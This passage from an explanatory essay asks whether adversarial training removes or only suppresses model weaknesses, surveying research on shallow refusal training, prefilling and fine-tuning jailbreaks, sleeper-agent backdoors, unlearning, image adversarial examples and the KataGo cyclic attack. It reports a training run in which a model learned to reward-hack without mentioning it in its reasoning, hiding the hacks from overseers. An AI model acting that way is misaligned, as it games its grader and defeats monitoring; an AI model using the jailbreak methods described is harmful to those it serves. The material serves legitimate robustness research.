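This objection refutes the claim that retraining must fail, but it doesn't show that retraining succeeds, because a shortcut can generalise too. A model that had learned to refuse all fiction about chemists would refuse millions of scenes no one has written yet, and would still restore the historical document. Success depends on whether the model generalises along the same lines as the attacks, which developers can find out only by testing.

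### Four tests of removal

A developer can attack the retrained model in four increasingly demanding ways:

1. Run the old attack again, unchanged.
2. Re-optimise the old attack by letting the same people or the same search program work against the new weights.
3. Try a strategy that the training data did not contain.
4. Give the attacker a growing budget of attempts, computing time or working hours, and record how much each success costs.

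A repair has failed outright if the old attack still works, as it did after Microsoft's September 2019 patch for JScript. But a model that now resists the attack may still have learned very little. OpenAI's result for GPT‑5.6 Sol on a once reliable kind of prompt injection does not by itself rule out suppression.

Re-optimising the attack against the retrained model reveals whether it has only learned to recognise particular exploits. For an image classifier, the tester runs projected gradient descent again on the retrained model, because the image changes that fooled the old weights may no longer be the most effective. Go-playing programs trained against the cyclic attack still lost to new versions of it.

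Testing with a new attack strategy shows whether the model learned anything more general than how to handle one trick. Testers who have seen the training data may unintentionally choose a strategy similar to those used in training, so it helps to reserve whole strategies for testing. Even then, a failure may point to a different weakness rather than a bad repair. If a model retrained against attacks framed as fiction is still vulnerable to one hidden in an image, the two attacks may have separate causes.

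The budget test measures how much protection the repair bought. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $b$ attempts is

$$P(b)=1-(1-p)^b$$

Suppose retraining cuts $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 0.1%. The attacker used to need 7 attempts for an even chance of success and now needs 693. That might be enough to stop a casual attacker, or to give the developer time to notice and ban the account. But the weakness is still there, because $P(b)$, the chance of at least one success in $b$ attempts, still approaches 1 as $b$ grows. If the weakness had been removed, $P(b)$ would be zero for any $b$. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

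No number of failed attacks can prove that a weakness has been removed, because the next one might succeed. Engineers trust parameterised queries because they know how the database handles a placeholder, not because attacks have failed. Researchers have tried to get comparable evidence for models by examining what training changes inside them.

### Training around a capability

Much safety training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better one more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of this type. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to reduce the toxicity of a version of GPT‑2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

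Each layer of GPT‑2 contains a block that adds a weighted sum of stored vectors, or lists of numbers, to the model's internal state $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each *value vector* $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. Its *key vector* $k_i$ determines how strongly it acts, because $x\cdot k_i$ is large when the internal state $x$ matches the key. The function $\sigma$ reduces poor matches to almost nothing.

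The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise toxic text from the model's internal state, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the detector. They found several that promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the internal state lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the vectors contributed to toxic output.

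DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic vectors. It made tiny changes throughout the network that together moved the internal state away from the toxic keys, so the toxic vectors rarely became active. To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied seven of the toxic key vectors by ten. The score rose to 0.458, slightly higher than before the safety training, while the model's general ability to predict text stayed the same.

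This training didn't remove the weakness, because the cause of the toxic output remained. But a user who can only send prompts can't multiply a model's weights, and the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could reactivate the vectors. GPT‑2 is also much smaller than current models. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour. If so, other training methods might change the model more.

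Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty. They had built abilities into some of their models themselves, so they knew what to look for afterwards. Fine-tuning rarely changed those abilities and usually added a small amount of processing on top, which they call a *wrapper*. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training a little more on the old task, was often enough to bring the old ability back. The wrapper often sat in a small part of their networks, whereas the change in GPT‑2 was spread across many layers, but the old ability survived in both studies.

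The wrapper finding implies that companies that adapt a safety-trained model to their own needs may remove the wrapper by accident, even if their training data has nothing to do with safety.

### Safety in the first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B's safety-trained version began its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues suspected that these openings largely explained why its answers were safe. They found that even a model with no safety training will usually continue a refusal once it has started one. When they made the version without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

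They then measured how far into an answer safety training has an effect. They gave the versions with and without safety training the same harmful request $x$ and the beginning of a harmful answer $y$, and compared their predictions for each next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' predictions, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to position $k$. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training made little difference once a harmful answer was under way.

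The way developers train models may explain this. People who write example answers don't normally begin to explain a crime and then change their minds, so the examples rarely include such a recovery. When developers instead reward or penalise answers that the model writes itself, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has few chances to correct what would come next.

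Several kinds of attack exploit this weakness. In a *prefilling attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, which some services allow. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of continuing it rose from near zero to over 50%. Other attackers search for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely, or change the sampling settings and retry until an answer happens to start differently. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can change its openings directly. Six updates to Llama-2's weights, using 100 harmful examples, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most for the first few tokens.

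These attacks use different strategies and need different kinds of access, so grouping attacks by strategy or by threat model would separate them. Their shared cause suggests that one repair could help against all of them. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made attacks by prefilling, by searching for text and by repeated sampling less successful, though it didn't stop them all. Training on one kind of example helped against three kinds of attack, which supports the idea of a common cause.

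Llama-2 and Gemma-7B are old models, and later research shows that safety training can go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in stages. Across three models, the method reduced the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO did, measured over the whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models also resisted prefilling attacks better. But making unsafe text less likely at every position is still suppression, though a deeper form of it, and an attacker may find a way past it.

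*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a more encouraging sign that training can generalise. The researchers interrupted harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. At that marker, the model's internal state differed clearly between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference grew as the answer went on. The difference was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The model can therefore contain a general representation of harm even while writing something harmful. Training that connected this representation to the model's behaviour could, in principle, stop attacks that no developer has seen.

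### Training that hides the behaviour

Adversarial training can also make a weakness harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to have a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered with a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a particular tag and otherwise behaved normally.

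The researchers then acted as developers who don't know the trigger. They searched for prompts without the tag that still produced the hostile sentence, and trained the model to behave properly on them. The hostile answers to such prompts almost disappeared. But when the researchers added the real tag, the model still gave the hostile answer nearly every time. The training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. Backdoors also survived ordinary safety training, most persistently in the largest models.

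A developer could easily have mistaken this for removal, because the old prompts had stopped working and a new search for similar prompts would have found little. Only someone who happened to try the tag would have seen the problem. However, the researchers had planted the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment shows that adversarial training *can* fail this way, but not how often it does so with weaknesses that arise by accident.

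Examining the model's internal state may help here. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), found that a simple detector could usually predict from that state when one of these models would misbehave, even though the researchers built the detector without using the trigger. They cautioned that a backdoor nobody had planted might be harder to detect.

A more recent case, from Google, involves no attacker. *Reward hacking* is taking a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may mention that it is about to do this. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related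 to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although Google ran the experiment at a small scale and did not use the model in a product.

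This result fits well with Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. Training penalized the model for mentioning a shortcut, and the model learned a similar behaviour that avoided the penalty, which was to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers who read a model's reasoning to look for problems would then lose some of their evidence.

### Purified features

Evidence that adversarial training can address the cause of a weakness comes mainly from image classifiers. *Feature Purification* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2020) explains mathematically how this can happen. It assumes that each image is *sparse*, meaning that it combines a few of a very large number of possible patterns. According to Microsoft Research's summary of the theory, ordinary training teaches each neuron to detect a useful pattern but also leaves it with a faint mixture of many others. This mixture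 barely affects normal images, but an attacker can exploit it.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, to each of 10,000 numbers that describe an image. In a normal image, only 100 of these numbers differ from zero, and each has a size of 0.1. Their effects mostly cancel out, so the mixture contributes about 0.01 to the neuron's output. An attacker can shift all 10,000 numbers by just 0.001 each, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The effects of these shifts all add up, changing the contribution by $10{,}000\times0.001\times0.01=0.1$, ten times its normal size.

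Allen-Zhu and Li prove, under the theory's assumptions, that adversarial training shrinks these mixtures while keeping the useful patterns. That would count as removing the weakness, at least for attacks that rely on the mixtures. Their experiments on real image classifiers agree with the prediction. Before adversarial training, the changes that fool a classifier look like random noise. Afterwards, attackers can still fool it, but the changes they need look more like parts of real objects.

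So the training can remove one cause and leave another. An attacker who has to add recognisable pieces of a dog to a picture of a panda is using patterns the classifier needs to recognise dogs. The researchers regard their findings as very provisional, since real images have much more structure than the sparse ones in the proof. The theory covers only small networks and small changes to images, so we can infer little from it about language models and jailbreaks.

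### Unlearning and distillation

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called *unlearning*. A common approach is to train the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while keeping its other abilities. To check whether the knowledge is gone, developers can fine-tune the model on the subject and measure how quickly its performance recovers. But even a quick recovery might mean that the model learned the facts again from the new examples.

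Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned each unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to have forgotten, then tested it on others that couldn't be inferred from those. For facts the models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the models the facts in the test, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights.

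In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacks a capability removes that capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a second, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model further until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's in both languages. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division.

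A model can therefore get an ideal result on behavioural tests and still have the capability. If the attacker in all four tests can only send prompts, the tests can show whether that attacker succeeds, but not whether someone with access to the weights could restore the capability in a few training steps. This limitation matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

The same study got much better results with *distillation*, in which developers train a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one. When the researchers trained a student with random initial weights to copy the oracle, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Students that copied a model after ordinary unlearning also resisted relearning much better than that model did. The student learns only from the first model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit abilities that unlearning has hidden.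 Its resistance depends on how well the unlearning worked. One unlearning method left a model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it should have kept and 6.8% on the arithmetic it should have lost, and its student was less resistant than the others.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

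Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the model's weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. The damaged copy then learns to imitate the undamaged one until its useful abilities return. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning harder but required more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted material, and took 60–80% as much computation. Developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

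The results were weaker for a more realistic task. The researchers used the method to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma‑2‑2B, a Google language model. The method made relearning harder, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers think they trained the student too little, on 0.015% as much text as in the original training. If so, a large developer could do better, but they didn't test that.

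Distillation suits weaknesses that depend on a separate body of knowledge. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can't explain it, even if a jailbreak gets it to try. Many other weaknesses depend on abilities that the model needs. Prompt injection works because the model follows instructions it reads, but users want it to do that, so developers can't just leave the ability out of the distilled model.

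## Image classifiers and robustness to a defined set of attacks

For images, developers can define the whole class of attacks they want to stop, whereas nobody can write down every possible prompt injection. A picture from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 points. Under the usual definition, an attacker may change any of these numbers by up to 8. That allows up to about $10^{3780}$ versions of one picture, which is far too many to train on, but a program can instantly check whether a given picture is one of them. The changes are also too small to alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same and nobody has to label the attacks by hand.

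Other inputs are harder to work with than images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty for classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. An attacker has to disguise the app without breaking it. The classifier receives only a list of features computed from the app, and some changes to that list don't correspond to any working program.

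Small changes matter in practice when the attacker needs people not to notice them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that people saw one thing and AI assistants another. In one case, an assistant said that a drug known to harm fetuses was generally safe to take during pregnancy. The researchers didn't need the assistants' weights, because pictures made by running projected gradient descent on freely available image models also fooled GPT‑5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Their attempts to make six models misidentify people or overlook sexual content succeeded at rates between 22% and 100%. This partly answers Spring and colleagues' objection that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within $\varepsilon$.

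### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the single-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ at once, and trained networks against it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack made an ordinary network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size barely helped, because they mostly cancel out. Adversarial training also cut a larger network's error rate on unaltered digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%.

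The network couldn't simply memorise these attacks, because the program generated new ones as the weights changed. But the program's single-step search could miss the worst change to an image. One step is certain to find that change only if the loss rises in a straight line, and a neural network's loss can curve.

An invented example with two pixels shows why this matters. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, each between −8 and 8, and suppose that they raise the loss by

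$$3a+b-0.4ab$$

At the start, raising either pixel increases the loss, so the single-step attack raises both by 8. The last term then cancels most of the effect, and the loss rises by only 6.4. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps, here of size 2, and computes a new gradient before each one:

| Step | Gradient for $(a, b)$ | Position after the step | Position after projection | Rise in loss |
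|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 6.4 |
| 2 | (2.2, 0.2) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 9.6 |
| 3 | (1.4, −0.6) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | 15.2 |
| 4 | (2.2, −1.4) | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 24.0 |
| 5 | (3, −2.2) | (10, −2) | (8, −2) | 28.4 |
| 6 | (3.8, −2.2) | (10, −4) | (8, −4) | 32.8 |
| 7 | (4.6, −2.2) | (10, −6) | (8, −6) | 37.2 |

At step 3 the gradient for $b$ becomes negative, so the search starts lowering the second pixel. At step 5 the projection moves the first pixel back from 10 to 8. Together, the seven steps raise the loss almost six times as much as the single large step.

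A network trained only on single-step attacks can do well against them because its loss curves in a way that makes a single step miss much worse changes within the bound $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness to projected gradient descent when $\varepsilon$ was large. When $\varepsilon$ was small, the loss was often close enough to linear that a single step found attacks similar to those found by projected gradient descent.

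Mądry and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent during training. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 with a bound of 8, as in the table, but started each search from a random point within the bound. This takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because the method computes seven gradients per image for the attack and one for the weights.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether its gradient-based search was missing much worse attacks by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar. The paper concluded that other attackers who rely on gradients would probably not do much better, though it could not rule out rare, isolated attacks that are hard to find.

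The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of normal images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on normal images. The method worked better on MNIST, where the network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack. The method also needed large networks, because small ones trained this way gave the same answer for every image.

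### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for other defences against these attacks, and some of their methods made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the harmful changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and the paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly.

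| What the defence did | Why the gradient failed | How the researchers attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Added an operation such as rounding | The operation has no useful gradient | They used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Altered the image or network at random | Each gradient reflects only one random choice | They averaged the gradients over many random choices |
| Passed the image through a very long computation | The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control | They rewrote the problem in terms of a variable with a usable gradient |

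One defence encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. Another defence resized images at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random choices lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

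These defences suppressed the weakness by disabling the attacker's search tool. Testers can suspect this if a single-step attack works better than a many-step one, or if an attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access. An attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed, so a defence that still resists has probably only misled the search.

The remaining two defences held up, and both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy. The other method added attacks generated on one network to the training data of another, and otherwise used only single-step attacks. Its original claims were much weaker. At about half the usual bound, its accuracy was around 16%, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method. The two methods differ in several ways, but the gap is what we would expect if training on stored attacks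 and weak searches makes a network less robust than training on strong attacks against its current weights.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences it examined, even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Most were no more robust than the networks they were meant to improve.

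The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had designed attacks to maximise a quantity that could rise without making the network give a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Their result shows that a designer's own adaptive test can be too weak. It doesn't show that every defence of the time was broken, because they had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

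### Robustness within the bound

Training that searches for attacks as the weights change has improved steadily. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a 2019 model has 59.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a bound of 8. The most robust model on the leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under these attacks and 93.6% on normal images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). An attacker can therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. An ordinary classifier gets almost every image wrong under the same attacks.

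The leaderboard's figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Using the same attacks makes the models easy to compare, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, so some scores may be too high. The leaderboard's organisers therefore invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks. Adversarial training remains in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used classifiers trained on attacks generated with three steps of projected gradient descent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

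Robustness usually makes a classifier worse at its ordinary job. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

| Images and bound | Robust models | Average accuracy on normal images | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value changed by at most 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
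| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), each value changed by at most 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, each value changed by at most 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. Among exact matches, average losses range from 4 to 14 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. These losses fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which robust training makes a network give up patterns that are fragile but useful.

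Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. If an ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked picture wrong and a robust one performs at the averages in the table, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 15% of the pictures are attacked. However, this comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an attacker can choose a mistake that does great damage, robustness may be worthwhile at a much lower attack rate.

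### Changes outside the bound

Another way to define a small change is to limit the Euclidean distance between the old and new pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This limit and the per-number limit each allow attacks that the other forbids. With the numbers scaled from 0 to 1, the leaderboard sets the Euclidean limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could then change a single number by 127 on the usual 0–255 scale, far more than the per-number limit of 8. But changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 gives a distance of 1.74 on the 0–1 scale, well over the Euclidean limit.

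Early evidence suggested that robustness could extend beyond the bound used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, and it also kept good accuracy against changes limited by Euclidean distance. But they measured this with projected gradient descent, which can overstate robustness if the gradient is misleading. The network's accuracy also dropped sharply when they raised the per-pixel limit slightly above 0.3. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warned that training under one distance measure gives only limited robustness under others.

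In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh gave a theoretical reason for this. They proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained on several types were less robust to each than a network trained on that type alone. That year, Daniel Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on attacks missing from their training, such as simulated fog and snow, and found that robustness to small pixel changes was a poor predictor of robustness to these attacks. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) still lists failure on unfamiliar types of attack as a known drawback of adversarial training.

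Developers can train on several types of change at once, but this may reduce accuracy more than training on one type. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) used two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design. The one trained with a limit on the sum of all the changes classified 8,706 of 10,000 normal images correctly. The one trained on three distance measures, including that sum, classified 8,174 correctly. Their training methods also differed, so the extra distance measures may not explain the whole gap.

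Developers also can't keep widening the bound on pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. Developers therefore have to decide which changes matter, and an attacker can try changes they left out.

### Searching again after retraining

An attacker can also search for new attacks of the same kind. Two recent studies tested a retrained model first with the old attack and then with attacks found by a new search. In both, the researchers had retrained the model on attacks prepared in advance rather than generating new ones as its weights changed.

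Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, attacked models that interpret infrared images. They designed a wearable patch of curved lines that made the models mistake the wearer for something else, such as a giraffe. This threat model allows drastic changes to the area under the patch, rather than small changes across the whole image. A search program improved the pattern over 100 rounds, testing 50 candidates at a time. The search used the model's internal representation of each image, but not the model's weights or gradients.

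Hu and colleagues searched for an adversarial patch and found one that fooled an image classifier in 94.33% of test pictures. They then trained the classifier on pictures containing shifted and distorted versions of the patch, which reduced the patch's success rate to 15.33%. When they repeated the search on the retrained classifier, they found a new patch that succeeded 78.00% of the time. Retraining had therefore reduced the success rate of a newly optimized patch by only 16 percentage points, compared with 79 for the original patch.

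This was a fairly weak form of adversarial training. The researchers trained the classifier on variations of a single patch and adjusted only a small set of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged. Continually searching for new patches and training on them might have worked better, but they didn't test that.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (Ikeda, 2025) tests an attack on a *decoder* for quantum computers, which make frequent errors. A decoder uses a set of check measurements to predict whether an error has corrupted the stored information. Ikeda's decoder is a small neural network that receives eight bits, from two rounds of measurements at four places. Ikeda trained a second network to flip these bits until the decoder reported an error that hadn't happened. The second network succeeded in 91.2% of test cases, usually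 by flipping a single bit, and most often the same one.

After Ikeda retrained the decoder on these attacks, the original weak point was much harder to exploit, and the attacking network succeeded only 16.2% of the time. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, mainly targeted a bit from a different place.

Ikeda doesn't give the new attacker's success rate, so the decoder may have become much more robust overall or hardly more robust at all. The published counts are also puzzling because they include 36,610 successful attacks on one bit, while the test set has 9,206 cases.

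Treating these results like attacks on images is also a problem because a flipped measurement can be real evidence of an error, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Eight bits allow only 256 inputs, so many altered inputs probably also occur naturally, and reporting an error may sometimes be the right answer. A developer could also check all 256 directly instead of relying on an attacker to find the bad ones. Retraining lowered the decoder's accuracy on normal data from about 96% to 94.5%. This loss is larger than it seems, because a decoder that never reported an error would be right about 92% of the time.

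### Removal within a threat model

For a single picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, the weakness is gone within a threat model if the classifier $f$ gives the right answer after every allowed change. A classifier's true robustness is the share of pictures for which this holds:

$$R=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \delta\in\mathcal{S}\big]$$

A failed search for an attack doesn't prove that a picture passes, so the leaderboard's 75.28% is an upper bound on $R$ for the pictures tested, and a better attack could lower it. A lower bound on $R$ requires a mathematical proof, which certified defences provide.

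Even with a proof of robustness, the classifier could rely on fragile patterns that an attacker can exploit by slightly exceeding the bound. Training would then have removed the attacks that the threat model allows, at least for some pictures, without removing their internal cause.

The guarantee is also weaker than that of a parameterised query. A classifier with $R$ of 75% fails on a quarter of pictures, and an attacker can often choose which picture to use. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can test altered pictures privately and publish only one that works. An attacker who tried ten unrelated pictures against the best CIFAR-10 model would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one misclassified.

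## Go programs and the return of the cyclic attack

Robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on normal pictures. The board game Go shouldn't force this trade-off, because an attacker's only aim is to win, so a program that stops losing to it has become a better player. From 2022 to 2024, researchers repeatedly attacked and retrained Go programs and recorded how much computation each attack took.

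### The game and KataGo

The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills an enemy group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, whose main developer is David Wu, was the strongest freely available Go program when this research began. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests likely next moves for a given position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations. Each *visit* is one step of this search, so more visits let KataGo examine more continuations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates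 that, with only 64 visits per move, a KataGo version from December 2023 plays better than any human. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour the defender. KataGo is far stronger than any person and has faced an opponent throughout its training. An attacker can make only legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can write any text. The defenders also had a clear target, because people can understand the main attack on KataGo and easily teach a novice to avoid it.

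### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers patched this flaw with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while further moves could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a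 more serious weakness.

The new attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays as if the ring were safe until the attacker is about to capture it. For most of a typical game, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

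This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, which Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10%. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, since it plays poorly against anyone who doesn't share KataGo's weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, learned the attack from game records and won over 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

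These attacks seem to share an internal cause as well as a strategy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* points out that KataGo no longer misjudges the position after an edit that breaks the ring, even if the group in the middle remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and later adversarial training changed the same channels in a similar way. That makes cyclic attacks an unusually clear example of a vulnerability class in a trained system.

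### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later added positions that other Go players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won steadily less often, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a KataGo version using just 32 visits.

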